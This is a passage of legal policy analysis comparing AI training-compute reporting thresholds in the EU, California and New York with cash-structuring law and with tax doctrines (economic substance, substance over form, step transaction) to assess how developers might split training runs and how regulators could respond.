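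The AI laws do not have separate offences for forgetting to report and for falsifying a report. The EU must consider the gravity of an infringement when it sets a fine, and California must consider the severity of a violation, but in each jurisdiction the maximum penalty is the same whether the developer forgot or lied.

### Cash deposits, where splitting is the offence

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, which helps the government find money laundering and tax evasion. Some customers responded by dividing large sums into smaller deposits. Prosecutors charged them with concealing facts from the government under section 1001, among other offences, but several courts rejected the charges because the duty to report belonged to the bank, not the customer. In 1986 Congress made it a crime, under what is now 31 U.S.C. 5324, to split or otherwise structure a transaction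 for the purpose of evading the bank's reporting duty.

A restaurant owner who takes in $27,000 and deposits $9,000 on each of three days to prevent a report commits the offence, even if the money is legal and every deposit slip is accurate. Depositing $9,000 a day because the restaurant earns that much is not the offence.

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler brought $100,000 in cash to a Nevada casino to pay a debt. The casino told him it would have to report any cash payment above $10,000, so he went to banks and bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each to avoid a report. The statute then punished only "willful" violations, and the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the government also had to prove he knew that splitting the transactions this way, known as structuring, was illegal. The majority observed that people may have innocent reasons for avoiding a report, such as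 fear of burglary.

Congress responded within the year by giving the structuring offence its own penalty that does not require willfulness. Prosecutors must now prove that the defendant knew of the reporting rule and split the transaction to evade it, but not that the defendant knew this was a crime. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. The tax authorities later used this broad offence to seize money from small businesses that had done nothing else wrong. In 2019 Congress limited such seizures to money from illegal sources or money structured to hide another crime.

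Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, borrow the term "structuring" from this area of law. They define "compute structuring" as splitting or modifying computing work to avoid regulation, and compare it to dividing cash transactions. The comparison fits cloud companies best. If a law required them to report large training runs, a customer who divided a run between two of them would be doing what Ratzlaf did with the banks. The comparison fits the EU's notification duty less well, because that duty falls on the developer and the law already adds the phases together, so a developer that splits its own 1.6T run and stays silent has failed to notify.

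None of the EU, Californian and New York laws makes it an offence to split training to avoid a threshold. New York's comes closest because it applies to any "person" who has used enough compute, and the New York State Senate's text defines "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". If two companies agree that one will train a model for 0.9T and the other for a further 0.7T, the state could argue that together they are one person that used 1.6T. California's SB 53 has no such definition, so New York may have partly closed a gap for cooperating companies that California left open. But the definition only affects who counts as the developer and does not make the agreement itself unlawful.

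### Honest error and the 30% margin

The European Commission lets providers estimate compute by any method, as long as the figure is, in their best judgment, accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. If a provider reports 0.8T, the true total may be anywhere from 0.56T to 1.04T, so a model can be above the threshold even if its provider's estimate was acceptable.

This does not raise the threshold to 1.3T. A 1.04T model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities whatever its provider estimated, and the provider must notify the Commission when it discovers the true figure. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the two weeks can start when the model crosses the threshold, even if the provider has not noticed. But a fine requires intention or negligence, so a provider that estimated carefully and documented its assumptions should not be fined.

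A provider could not use the 30% margin to report the 1.6T run in the main example as below the threshold T, because the lowest estimate whose margin would include 1.6T is about 1.23T, well above T. A provider whose estimate is 0.77T or less can be confident that its compute is below T, because 0.77T plus 30% is almost exactly T. A provider whose estimate is between 0.77T and T would be wise to check its figures more often.

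A large error also becomes harder to excuse as training goes on. The Commission allows the 30% margin partly because providers have to estimate before they finish training, but once the run is over, a provider can count the hours its chips actually worked.

Choosing a figure because it is below the threshold is different from making an honest error. Suppose a company's engineers estimate that training a model will take between 0.85T and 1.25T, most likely 1.05T, and a manager records 0.85T so that the company need not notify. That figure was not the company's best judgment, even though 1.05T is within 30% of it. The duty to notify also arises once the company can foresee that crossing the threshold is reasonably likely, and its own engineers thought it more likely than not. If an email shows why the manager picked 0.85T, the Commission would have good evidence that the breach was intentional.

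The American laws allow no margin of error, so any model above 10^26 operations is a frontier model, even if its developer reasonably estimated that it would use less. A reasonable mistake can excuse an inaccurate statement in California and New York, but neither state's law lists it as a defense for failing to file a report.

### Five cases, from lawful to unlawful

1. **A smaller model.** A company plans a 1.2T model, reads the law, and trains a 0.95T model instead. This is lawful in the EU, California and New York, even if the company's only reason was to avoid the duties. It resembles depositing $9,000 when $9,000 is all one has.

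2. **An ambiguous reading, disclosed.** A company makes two 0.95T versions of one 0.8T base model and counts them separately, although the guidelines leave open whether they are a single model of 1.1T. It sends the AI Office all the figures and explains its reading. If the reading is right, the company has no duty to notify. If it is wrong, the company has missed a notification, but it would be hard to call a company negligent for asking the regulator about a real ambiguity. Tax law similarly reduces some penalties for taxpayers who disclose a doubtful position. Disclosure does not make the reading correct, though, and if the AI Office rejects it, the company can no longer rely on having been unsure.

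3. **The same reading, undisclosed.** The company counts in the same way but tells nobody. This is the clearest case of avoision among the five. No rule requires a company to send the Commission its legal reasoning, and if the Court of Justice later accepted the reading, there would have been no breach. If the court rejected it, a fine would depend on how reasonable the reading was and how carefully the company had reached it. A legal opinion written before training would help the company, while one written after the Commission's first letter would help much less. The company would lose most of its protection if the Commission asked about the model's compute and it answered "0.95T" without mentioning the other version. In California the difference between disclosing and not disclosing matters less, because SB 53 provides no procedure for asking.

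4. **An unplanned later phase, unreported.** A company releases a 0.9T model in January, decides in June to train it for another 0.7T, and never tells the Commission. This is unlawful in the EU. The company has been in breach since two weeks after the June decision. It was at least negligent, and if its managers knew the rule, the breach was intentional. It has told no lie, so under the reasoning in *Spies* this would be a failure to act, not an attempt to evade. In California the silence about compute breaks no rule by itself. The violation comes when the company releases the 1.6T model without a transparency report, or earlier if it is a large developer without a framework. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) sensibly advises companies to keep checking whether the law covers them.

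5. **Altered records.** A company trains one model for 1.6T, then changes its records to make the two phases look like unrelated projects. This is plainly evasion, and the clearest violation of the five. In the EU the failure to notify is intentional, and handing over the records in response to a request would be a separate infringement. In the United States, anyone who falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to twenty years in prison under 18 U.S.C. 1519, and New York punishes false entries in business records made with intent to defraud. SB 53 itself adds surprisingly little. It does not prohibit false internal records, so its penalty would be for the missing report, with the same $1 million cap as in the fourth case. The alteration would mainly matter as evidence, because a company that rewrote its records could hardly claim to have misunderstood the rule. Merely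 giving the phases different project names would not be falsification if the records still showed that the second phase started from the first phase's weights.

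## Substance over form applied to a split run

Some ways of splitting a run satisfy the wording of a compute law without changing much about the model. In California, for example, a parent company could have a new subsidiary do the last 0.7T of a 1.6T run and argue that neither company used more than T. The companies would not have to lie or hide anything, so the rules on misreporting may not apply. Tax authorities have challenged similar arrangements for ninety years under the doctrine of substance over form, which applies the law to what a transaction really is, whatever its legal form. No court appears to have applied the doctrine to training compute, but the tax cases show what it would require.

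### Gregory v. Helvering

The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory owned all of the United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell those shares and keep the money. If United had handed the shares to her, she would have owed tax on a dividend, which was higher than the tax on a capital gain.

The law at the time did not tax shareholders on shares they received in a corporate "reorganization", which included a company's transfer of assets to another company that its own shareholders controlled. According to LexPlug's *Gregory v. Helvering*, Gregory used this rule in September 1928. She created the Averill Corporation on 18 September. Three days later United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all its own shares to her. On 24 September Averill began to wind up and gave her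 the Monitor shares, which she immediately sold for about $133,000. Averill did no other business.

The tax commissioner ignored Averill and taxed Gregory as if United had paid her a dividend. Freeman Law's *Gregory v. Helvering* recounts that the Board of Tax Appeals sided with Gregory, but an appeals court reversed its decision. The Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court. It conceded that a taxpayer's right to reduce her taxes, or avoid them altogether, "by means which the law permits, cannot be doubted". But it held that what she did, apart from her tax motive, also had to be what the statute intended. The Court called the plan "an elaborate and devious form of conveyance masquerading as a corporate reorganization", because Congress had meant to help companies reorganize their businesses and Averill had no business.

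Gregory lost because her plan had no purpose besides saving tax, even though she had not lied and Averill was a validly formed company. Wanting to save tax was not itself wrong, and by the same reasoning, a developer does nothing wrong merely by wanting to stay below a compute threshold.

### The two-part test and its penalties

Courts developed *Gregory* into the economic substance doctrine, and in 2010 Congress wrote a test for it into the tax code as 26 U.S.C. 7701(o). Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if it meets both of these conditions:

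- The transaction changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from its effect on federal income tax.
- The taxpayer has a substantial purpose for the transaction, apart from that tax effect.

Before 2010, some courts accepted either condition alone. A taxpayer who fails the test loses the tax benefit and pays a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the relevant facts with the tax return. Good faith is no defense, so a favorable legal opinion does not remove the penalty.

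In *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), Judge Jones of the US Tax Court applied the test to two small insurance companies that Sunil Patel, a Texas eye surgeon, had set up to insure his own businesses. The businesses deducted their premiums, and the insurers owed no tax on premium income if it stayed within a yearly ceiling of $1.2 million, later $2.2 million. Over four years the businesses paid the insurers about $4.5 million. They also kept their commercial insurance, which covered many of the same risks for $68,000 to $106,000 a year. Patel's assistant had emailed to ask for the most he could pay in. Just over half of the premiums went through a reinsurance pool, and much of that money came back within a year. The court held that the arrangement met neither condition.

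For two of the years, Patel faced the 40% rate because he had not disclosed enough. Jones wrote that a disclosure need not include every fact but must alert the tax authority to the nature of the transaction. It has to be more than "a clue that would intrigue the likes of Sherlock Holmes". According to National Law Review's *Tax Court Confirms Codified Economic Substance Doctrine Requires Threshold Relevancy Determination* (2025), the taxpayer must also disclose the transaction when filing the return, because a later explanation does not lower the rate. Bloomberg Tax's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (2026) reports that the court approved 40% penalties in a similar case in May 2026.

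These penalties would be hard to apply to compute laws, because they are a percentage of unpaid tax, and a missing notification or transparency report leaves no tax unpaid. The rule about timing would be easier to apply. A regulator could be more lenient with a developer that explained a doubtful split before training, but not with one that explained it only after an investigation began.

### Frank Lyon, a form the Court respected

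In *Frank Lyon Co. v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted an unusual arrangement that saved tax. Worthen, a bank in Arkansas, wanted a new headquarters, but banking rules prevented it from financing the building in the ordinary way. It sold the building to the Frank Lyon Company as construction went on and leased it back. Lyon put in $500,000 and borrowed about $7.1 million from an insurance company. For the first 25 years, Worthen's rent exactly covered Lyon's loan payments. Worthen could buy the building back at prices that would return Lyon's $500,000 with 6% interest.

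The government argued that Worthen really owned the building and had borrowed $500,000 from Lyon, so Lyon could not deduct the building's depreciation. The Court ruled 7–2 for Lyon. Lyon was liable for the loan if Worthen failed to pay, and the parties were independent of each other. In a passage Jones quotes, the Court described the transaction as "compelled or encouraged by business or regulatory realities".

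A developer could rely on *Frank Lyon* if another law had forced it to divide a run, such as a limit on how much electricity one site may draw or a ban on moving medical data abroad. The compute threshold itself would not count, because the banking rules that applied to Worthen explained the sale and lease independently of the tax that Lyon saved.

### The British approach

British courts began from a position much more favorable to taxpayers. The Duke of Westminster signed deeds promising yearly payments to his gardener and other employees, who kept working for him. He could deduct these payments, but not wages, from his taxable income. The tax authority argued that the payments were wages in substance. In 1935 the House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected that argument 4–1. It held that people may arrange their affairs to reduce their tax, and that judges must respect the legal rights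 that a taxpayer's documents create.

The House of Lords took a different approach in *W. T. Ramsay Ltd v Inland Revenue Commissioners* (1981). A farming company with a taxable gain had bought a ready-made scheme built on two loans, one of which gained as much value as the other lost. The company claimed the loss and argued that the gain on the other loan was exempt. The judges looked at the scheme as a whole and found no real loss. Later judges explained *Ramsay* as ordinary statutory interpretation, in which a court works out a provision's purpose and decides whether the facts, viewed realistically, fall within it.

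The closest modern example to a split run is the UK Supreme Court's *Hurstwood Properties (A) Ltd and others v Rossendale Borough Council and another* (2021). Owners of empty commercial buildings in England must pay a local property tax called business rates. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2021) gives the statutory definition of an owner as "the person entitled to possession" of the property. Landlords therefore leased empty buildings to new companies, which became liable for the tax. Tax Journal's *Ramsay applied in Hurstwood Properties* notes that these companies had no assets and no real or planned business. The landlords then had the companies dissolved or put into liquidation.

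The court unanimously ruled against the landlords, although the leases were legally genuine. Parliament taxed empty buildings to encourage owners to bring them back into use. The person "entitled to possession" therefore had to be someone with a real and practical ability to do that, and the new companies had none. The decision allowed the councils' claims to go to trial. The UK Supreme Court described these claims as test cases for 55 others, some worth millions of pounds.

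Unlike section 7701(o), the British approach has no separate purpose test. The landlords' motive helped explain the leases, but the result depended on what "entitled to possession" meant. Courts have since used the same reasoning widely. vLex's *Hurstwood Properties (A) Ltd and Others v Rossendale Borough Council and another* lists 56 cases that cite the decision.

### The tests restated for training compute

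Compute laws aim to reduce the risks of capable models, so the natural replacement for economic position is the resulting model's abilities and risks. That model should be compared with the one the developer would have obtained from the same operations in a single run. A change in who controls the model may also matter, because it can affect the risk.

When the tax doctrine is applied to a split training run, the equivalent of a non-tax purpose is a reason for dividing the run other than the compute threshold. Common reasons are limited power, hardware faults, lower cost and the reuse of a base model in several products. Hardware faults are so common that an interruption alone doesn't show why a run was divided. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model.

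| Tax law | Training compute |
|---|---|
| Does the transaction change the taxpayer's economic position? | Does the division change the resulting model's abilities or risks? |
| Does the taxpayer have a substantial non-tax purpose? | Does the developer have a substantial reason to divide the run, apart from the threshold? |
| What is the statute for, and what really happened? (British approach) | What is the threshold for, and who really trained which model with how much compute? |

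### Two sites

If a developer trains one model with 0.8T at each of two sites, splitting the work changes neither the model's abilities nor its risks, so the plan fails the economic-position test. But it easily passes the purpose test if neither site has enough power for the whole run. Under California's threshold, a 1.6T run takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the developer needs about 51,000 chips to finish in 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the chips draw about 72 megawatts. A developer with two sites that can each supply 40 megawatts has to use both to finish in that time.

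Section 7701(o) requires a transaction to meet both conditions, so a court that copied it exactly would disregard this division even though the developer had an excellent reason for it. Disregarding the division would bring a penalty in tax law, but in compute law it would only mean adding 0.8T and 0.8T, which the EU and California do anyway. An honest developer loses nothing when regulators add together the compute from its sites, so they don't need to examine its motive first. Motive matters more in deciding whether to punish a developer that failed to report.

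The purpose test would matter more under a rule that depends on the site, like the one for large clusters in the revoked Executive Order 14110. A company with 120,000 chips could divide them between two data centres and say that neither had enough power for all of them. That might be true even if the company also wanted to avoid the reporting rule. As Jones notes, the federal appeals court for Texas, applying the law as it stood before section 7701(o), held that a taxpayer with mixed motives could satisfy the purpose test. A company that needed two sites and one that wanted to avoid the rule could have the same building permits and electricity contracts, so a regulator could tell them apart only with internal evidence, such as an email rejecting a cheaper single site because of the rule.

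### Four merged models

A model made by merging four 0.4T models may not match one trained with 1.6T in a single run. If it performs only as well as a model trained with 0.8T in a single run, the split has wasted half the compute and made a real difference to the model's abilities. If it performs like a 1.6T model, the split has changed little.

What the developer did with the components is the main evidence of its purpose. If it trained separate models for programming, law, chemistry and translation, and sold each before deciding to merge them, those products would be a substantial reason to train four models. A developer that trained all four at the same time, never used them separately and merged them the week they were finished would need a technical reason for the split. It might have one, since separate teams can work in parallel and a fault in one run does not stop the others.

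The tests would be most useful in California, where it is unclear whether a merged model's total includes the compute used to train all four components. If the merged model is as capable as one trained in a single run and the components had no other use, substance over form supports counting 1.6T. If the components were real products and the merged model is much weaker, the doctrine gives the state little help, and the state would have to rely on the wording of SB 53.

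A weak result is not a general defense, though, because the thresholds measure operations. A developer that wastes half its compute in a single 1.6T run still has a 1.6T model. The abilities test can help a court decide whether to disregard a split, but it cannot replace the count of operations. In the EU, where the components' compute counts in any case, a developer with a weak merged model should notify the Commission and use its test results to contest the presumption of systemic risk.

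### A company created to hold part of a run

The purpose test is much stronger against a company that exists only to do part of the training. Suppose a parent company trains a model for 0.9T and then creates a subsidiary for the other 0.7T. The subsidiary has no employees, rents the parent's chips with the parent's money, returns the weights and dissolves. The model is the same as if the parent had finished training it, and the parent controls it throughout. Power limits and hardware faults can't explain the subsidiary, because renting the chips to a different company changes neither.

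The subsidiary resembles Averill and the companies in the Rossendale case. Under the two-part test, a court would disregard it and treat the parent as having used 1.6T. A court following the British approach could reach the same result by interpreting SB 53's reference to a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power. If the law is meant to make those who decide to build a frontier model responsible for its risks, the person using the compute is the one who directs the training. The EU needs the doctrine less because the Commission already counts training that a subsidiary does on its parent's behalf.

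There can be ordinary business reasons for a separate company to own the chips. For example, investors may want to own a data centre through one to limit their losses if it fails. But such reasons do not explain why the company should count as the developer of the second phase. A court would look at whether the subsidiary had its own staff, other projects and money at risk, and whether it could have refused to return the weights. It would also look at dates, and a subsidiary created the day after an internal estimate of 1.6T would look suspicious.

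A split involving a really independent company is closer to Lyon. Suppose company B pays for its own 0.7T of training, chooses the data, bears the loss if the model fails and sells the result for its own profit. B would have a substantial reason to do the training, and control of the model would have changed in fact. Substance over form would therefore probably not close California's gap for independent companies, even if both knew about it and were willing to use it.

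### Summa Holdings and statutes that reward form

The doctrine is limited because legislatures sometimes want form to decide. In *Summa Holdings v. Commissioner* (2017), the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, found two examples. One was the Roth IRA, a retirement account whose growth is tax-free but which accepts only a few thousand dollars in contributions a year. The other was the DISC, a type of company to which exporters can pay commissions to reduce their tax, even if it does nothing to earn them.

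The Benenson family combined the two. Retirement accounts belonging to two of the sons acquired a DISC through small investments. The family's company, Summa Holdings, paid commissions to the DISC, which passed the money to the accounts as dividends. More than $5 million reached the accounts this way between 2002 and 2008. The tax authority argued that the dividends were essentially contributions above the legal limit (EY, 2017).

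The court rejected that argument because the family had used both devices for their "congressionally sanctioned purposes — tax avoidance". The opinion, which Tax Notes reproduces in *Sixth Circuit Reverses Tax Court Decision on DISC Commissions*, begins with the Roman emperor Caligula, who posted his tax laws too high and in print too small for anyone to read. The Benensons had complied with laws that everyone could read, and the court would not let the tax authority add conditions afterwards.

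*Summa Holdings* and *Patel* are especially relevant to compute thresholds because both involved a numerical limit. The government lost *Summa Holdings*, where the Benensons' accounts and DISC were exactly what Congress had described, and won *Patel*, where the arrangement was not really insurance. The business plan of Patel's first insurer openly proposed keeping premiums within the $1.2 million ceiling, which a real small insurer could lawfully have done.

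### When the economic substance test applies

American courts disagree about how to identify statutes that the doctrine does not affect. The disagreement comes from section 7701(o), which applies only to transactions to which the doctrine "is relevant". In *Patel*, Jones held that courts must decide relevance separately, before applying the two-part test, by looking at how earlier courts used the doctrine. It was relevant to Patel's arrangement because courts had applied it to similar insurance schemes.

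In April 2026, the Tenth Circuit took a broader view in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States*, decided 2–1. Liberty Global, an American company, wanted to sell its stake in a Belgian telecommunications group to its British parent, which would produce a gain of $2.4 billion. The company could deduct that gain if the Belgian group had enough accumulated profit, so it first reorganized the group to create $4.8 billion of profit on paper. It completed the sale before the last day of 2018, when the paper profit would have become taxable. The plan's four steps took four days. The company later sued for a refund of almost $110 million.

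Liberty Global admitted that the three preparatory steps did not meaningfully change its economic position and had no substantial non-tax purpose. It argued only that the doctrine was not relevant because the company had followed the tax code's rules exactly. The majority held that the doctrine is relevant when taxpayers apply the code mechanically to obtain a benefit that Congress did not intend. It also examined the four steps as a single transaction. It did not need the separate step-transaction tests for combining steps, because section 7701(o) defines a transaction to include a series of transactions.

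Judge Allison Eid dissented, arguing that the doctrine is relevant only if a statute's words depend on economic reality or the taxpayer's motive, as "loss", "indebtedness" and "owner" do. In her view, the date of a company's sale depends on neither, so Congress would have to fix its own mistake. The Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the case on 17 August 2026, with Eid and two other judges dissenting. Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* reports that industry groups had called the decision a blank check for the tax authority. TaxProf Blog's *Liberty Global and the Economic Substance Problem* (2026) sympathizes with the majority but cautions that Congress's intention is often hard to find in a large tax bill. It also notes that the plan included a real sale and that the Treasury later closed the gap by regulation.

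### Whether a compute threshold is a rule of form

There is a good case for treating a compute threshold like the rules in *Summa Holdings*. Legislators chose a number because it is easy to apply and developers can check it before training. They knew compute is a crude proxy for risk and a dangerous model could fall just below the line. If courts could treat a 0.95T model as over the threshold because it seemed to defeat the law's purpose, developers would lose the certainty the number gives them.

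That argument supports leaving the threshold as written, but it does not settle which operations count toward it. The EU counts compute "used for its training", and California's definitions depend on how much computing power trained a model and who used it. Those words refer to physical facts, much as "loss" and "owner" refer to economic ones. Even on Eid's narrow view, a court could therefore examine whether two supposed models were one, or whether a subsidiary really used the compute attributed to it. The majority's approach would also allow this, but a court would first have to decide what benefit the legislature had not intended. A developer that trains a smaller model is safe on either view.

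*Summa Holdings* is a stronger defense where lawmakers have deliberately left something out. The Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to train a teacher model, so a developer that distills a student within those rules is using an exclusion as written. The Court of Justice could still read the Act differently, but the developer would have good reason to object if the Commission ignored its own guidelines. In New York, the legislature removed the clause that covered distilled models. A state court that counted the teacher's compute on substance-over-form grounds would come close to restoring that clause.

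## The step-transaction doctrine applied to a split run

Under the step-transaction doctrine, an American court applies the law to formally separate steps as one transaction when they belong together. The doctrine is a branch of substance over form, and it suits a split run particularly well because it deals with sequences. Suppose a developer trains a model for 0.9T in spring and another 0.7T in autumn. Each step is below the threshold, but if a court combined them, the developer would have completed a single run of 1.6T.

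Courts have three tests for deciding which steps belong together:

- **Binding commitment:** at the first step, someone was already bound to take the later one.
- **End result:** the parties planned all the steps from the start in order to reach the final result.
- **Mutual interdependence:** the earlier steps would have been pointless without the later ones.

The tests are alternatives, and courts have not agreed on when to use each one. Judges of the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, have called them "notably abstruse", even for tax law.

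### Binding commitment

The binding commitment test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968). Pacific Telephone had moved its business in three states to a new company and wanted to pass the new company's shares to its own shareholders. The shareholders would owe no tax on the distribution if Pacific parted with enough shares to transfer 80% control. In 1961 Pacific let them buy about 57% of the shares for $16 each, when the market price was about $26. It offered them the other 43% in 1963.

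Some shareholders argued that the two offers were one distribution of 100%, so they owed nothing for 1961. The Court rejected this, holding that the 1961 offer could count as a first step only if there was "a binding commitment to take the later steps". Pacific had told shareholders only that it expected to offer the rest within about three years, and had promised no amount, date or price. The Court did not want the tax on the first offer to remain unsettled until Pacific decided on the second.

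Pacific's two offers were each below the 80% threshold but together exceeded it, much as training phases of 0.9T and 0.7T together exceed a threshold of T. But the shareholders wanted to be above the threshold, whereas a developer that splits a run wants to be below it.

Few courts now rely on this test. In *King Enterprises v. United States* (1969, reproduced by Tax Notes), the Court of Claims treated one company's purchase of another and their later merger as a single transaction, although the buyer had not been bound to merge them. The court wrote that the doctrine would be "a dead letter" if it covered only steps that the parties were bound to take. The test is especially weak against a single developer, because a company cannot contract with itself and so can cancel a second phase even after budgeting for it.

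### Two sales of McDonald's restaurants

The other two tests are easiest to understand from two cases in which McDonald's bought restaurants from franchise owners with its own stock. Owners who exchange their company's stock for the buyer's stock can usually postpone the tax on their gain because they are still investors, but if they sell for cash, they owe the tax at once. In both cases the owners soon sold their McDonald's stock, so the courts had to decide whether the exchange and the later sale were really one sale for cash.

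In the Seventh Circuit's *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois v. Commissioner* (1982), the owners wanted cash from the beginning. McDonald's offered them stock instead for accounting reasons, and agreed to include their shares in a public offering planned for June 1973. The merger took effect on 1 April. McDonald's postponed the offering after a negative report lowered its share price from $60 to $52, and the owners sold almost all their stock in October for more than $71 a share.

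The Tax Court had treated the merger and the sale as separate because no contract obliged the owners to sell. The Seventh Circuit reversed. It applied the interdependence test, asking whether the merger would have happened without the guarantees that the owners could sell their stock, and answered "certainly no". McDonald's wanted the steps combined because its subsidiaries could then claim larger deductions, worth $566,403 in tax. The government had argued for treating the steps separately.

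The government took the opposite position in the U.S. Tax Court's *Penrod v. Commissioner* (1987). McDonald's acquired the Penrod family's 16 Florida restaurants in May 1975, again for stock, and the family sold about 90% of the stock the following January. Jack Penrod, who led the group, was starting a rival chain called Wuv's and had incorporated it the day after the merger. The government argued that he had planned all along to turn his restaurants into cash.

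Under the end result test, a court combines steps if they were "pre-arranged parts of a single transaction intended from the outset" to reach the final result. The Tax Court found no such plan. McDonald's had suggested the merger, and Penrod had never asked for cash. In August he passed up his first chance to have the stock registered for sale. In October he arranged a $2 million loan for Wuv's, and his representative told the bank that he would keep about $2 million of McDonald's stock as security. The family decided to sell nearly all of its stock only later, when the price had risen and relations with McDonald's had soured. The court also found that the steps were not interdependent, so it treated the exchange and the sale as separate.

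Treasury regulations later changed the stock-retention rule that both cases applied, but courts still use the tests. The results differed because of what the owners had wanted when they agreed to the merger, not because of the time between the steps, which was six months in one case and eight in the other.

### Four sequences

The table shows how each test would probably treat four ways of dividing a run if a court were willing to apply the doctrine to training compute.

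| Sequence | Binding commitment | End result | Interdependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer pre-trains a model for 0.9T, then fine-tunes it for 0.2T that was already in the budget | Only if an outsider can insist on the fine-tuning | Yes | Usually |
| A developer openly releases a 0.9T base model and later trains it for another 0.7T | No | Only if it had planned the second phase before it started | No, if the first model was useful alone |
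| Company A trains a base model for 0.9T and passes it to friendly company B, which adds 0.29T | Yes, if a contract already required B's training | Yes, if they planned B's training from the start | Yes, if A's work would have been pointless without B's |
| A developer trains four models for 0.4T each and later merges them | Only if an outsider can insist on the merger | Yes, if it trained them in order to merge them | Yes, if they had no other use |

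The fine-tuning case depends largely on the budget. A developer that approves 1.1T of training before it starts has planned both stages. The stages are usually also interdependent, because a model that has only been pre-trained does not reliably follow instructions and is hard to sell as an assistant. That could be different if the developer also sells the base model to companies that fine-tune it themselves. A customer's contract for the finished assistant would satisfy even the binding commitment test.

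With the open release, the tests can conflict. If the developer decided to continue only after seeing how people used the model, the case resembles *Penrod* and the phases remain separate. If it had scheduled the second phase before training began, the phases meet the end result test. But the first phase still had value without the second, because other people could download the 0.9T model and build products with it, so a court would have to choose between the two tests. The release would be poor evidence of independent value if the developer replaced the weights with the 1.6T model three days later.

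The closest tax case to the hand-over to a friendly company is the Tenth Circuit's *Associated Wholesale Grocers v. United States* (1991). A company owned 99.97% of a subsidiary, Weston, and wanted to deduct a loss of about $2.35 million on it. The law barred the deduction if a parent closed down a subsidiary and still owned at least 80% of it when the parent received the assets. The parent therefore merged Weston into a company formed by the manager of one of its grocery stores, who wanted to buy that store. The manager's company paid $300,000 in cash and gave a note for about $9 million. On the same day, the parent bought back everything except the store for roughly the value of the note.

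The parent argued that it had owned none of Weston when the assets came back. The court disregarded the other company's momentary ownership, mainly because the contracts ended the merger agreement automatically if the buy-back agreement ended, and called for the buy-back to follow the merger immediately. The parent also claimed a business purpose, but the court found no earlier case in which a business purpose had ruled out the doctrine.

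If A's contract with B required B to train the model for 0.29T and return it, a court could also disregard B's temporary possession of the weights and treat A as having trained a 1.19T model. If B instead downloaded A's published weights with no arrangement between the companies, none of the tests would connect their work.

Whether the merged components count as one run depends mainly on when the developer decided to merge them. Four models trained at the same time for a planned merger meet the end result test, but four old products merged after the developer withdrew them do not. Economic substance defenses are less useful here because, after *Associated Wholesale Grocers*, a good reason for dividing the work does not rule out combining the steps, and the tests don't depend on how capable the final model is.

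### Evidence of a single plan

The most useful evidence dates from before the first phase. A budget that assigns 0.9T to spring and 0.7T to autumn, with a set number of tokens for each, shows a single plan. A general expectation in a roadmap that the company will keep improving its models is closer to Pacific's statement that it expected to sell more shares. Almost every developer expects this, and if that were enough, a court could treat a company's entire training history as one run.

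Hardware reservations can support the same conclusion. If a developer rents 50,000 chips for eight months and the first phase needs them for only four, it evidently planned to use them for something else afterwards. The reservation is strong evidence if internal records assign the remaining months to the same model, and weak evidence if the developer was training several models and had not decided which would get the chips.

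The training settings may also help. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights, toward the end of a run. A first phase that stops while the rate is still high suggests that the developer did not consider the model finished. But some developers routinely save weights at that stage to keep the option of training further, so this evidence should not decide a case by itself.

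Contracts matter most when two companies are involved, but a court can combine steps even without a written promise. The U.S. Tax Court recounts *Heintz v. Commissioner* (1955), in which the owners of an arms manufacturer sold it for cash and preferred stock. The buyers had assured them that a public offering planned for 30 days later would include the stock. The court combined the steps even though the 35-page agreement did not mention this assurance and the owners sold the stock privately five months later. So a developer could hardly avoid the doctrine by leaving B's promise to finish the model out of their contract.

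The time between training phases is easy to measure but a poor guide to whether they belong to one project. A three-day pause suggests one project and a two-year pause suggests two, but most cases would fall in between. A regulator would learn more from what happened during the pause. If the developer kept the team together, prepared data for the next phase and found no customers for the first model, it was probably waiting to continue. If it sold the model, moved the team to other work and later had to seek new approval, the phases look separate.

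The Penrods had the burden of proving the tax authority wrong, as taxpayers usually do. A regulator seeking to penalize a developer would normally have to prove its own case, so unclear records would tend to help the developer. Tax precedents in which the government won on thin evidence may therefore make the doctrine look stronger than it would be against a split run.

### Combining steps without inventing them

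A single plan is not always enough for a court to treat several steps as one transaction. In *Esmark v. Commissioner* (U.S. Tax Court, 1988), the holding company Esmark wanted to dispose of its energy business and buy back about half its own stock. If it had sold the business for cash to pay for the stock, it would have owed tax on a gain of about $453 million. Instead, the oil company Mobil bought about 54% of Esmark's stock from the public at $60 a share and exchanged it for the energy business on the day it completed the purchase. Esmark had chosen this arrangement mainly to save tax.

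The government argued that Esmark had really sold the business to Mobil for cash and then bought back its stock. Nobody disputed that the steps belonged to one plan, but the Tax Court held that a plan alone does not justify applying the doctrine. The doctrine combines "individually meaningless steps", whereas Mobil's purchase and exchange each had lasting effects. The government's version also replaced the actual steps with ones that never happened, since Esmark had neither received cash from Mobil nor made an offer to its own shareholders. In a later decision, reproduced in Tax Notes (2017), the Tax Court followed *Esmark* and noted that the Seventh Circuit had affirmed it in 1989.

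The distinction between combining and inventing steps is most useful for training compute when a developer makes several models. The developer that makes two 0.95T versions of one base model, one for programmers and one for scientists, has used 1.1T in total under a single plan. But neither version received both sets of training, so a court would have to invent a step to find a 1.1T model. A court also could not treat four component models as merged if the developer had kept them separate.

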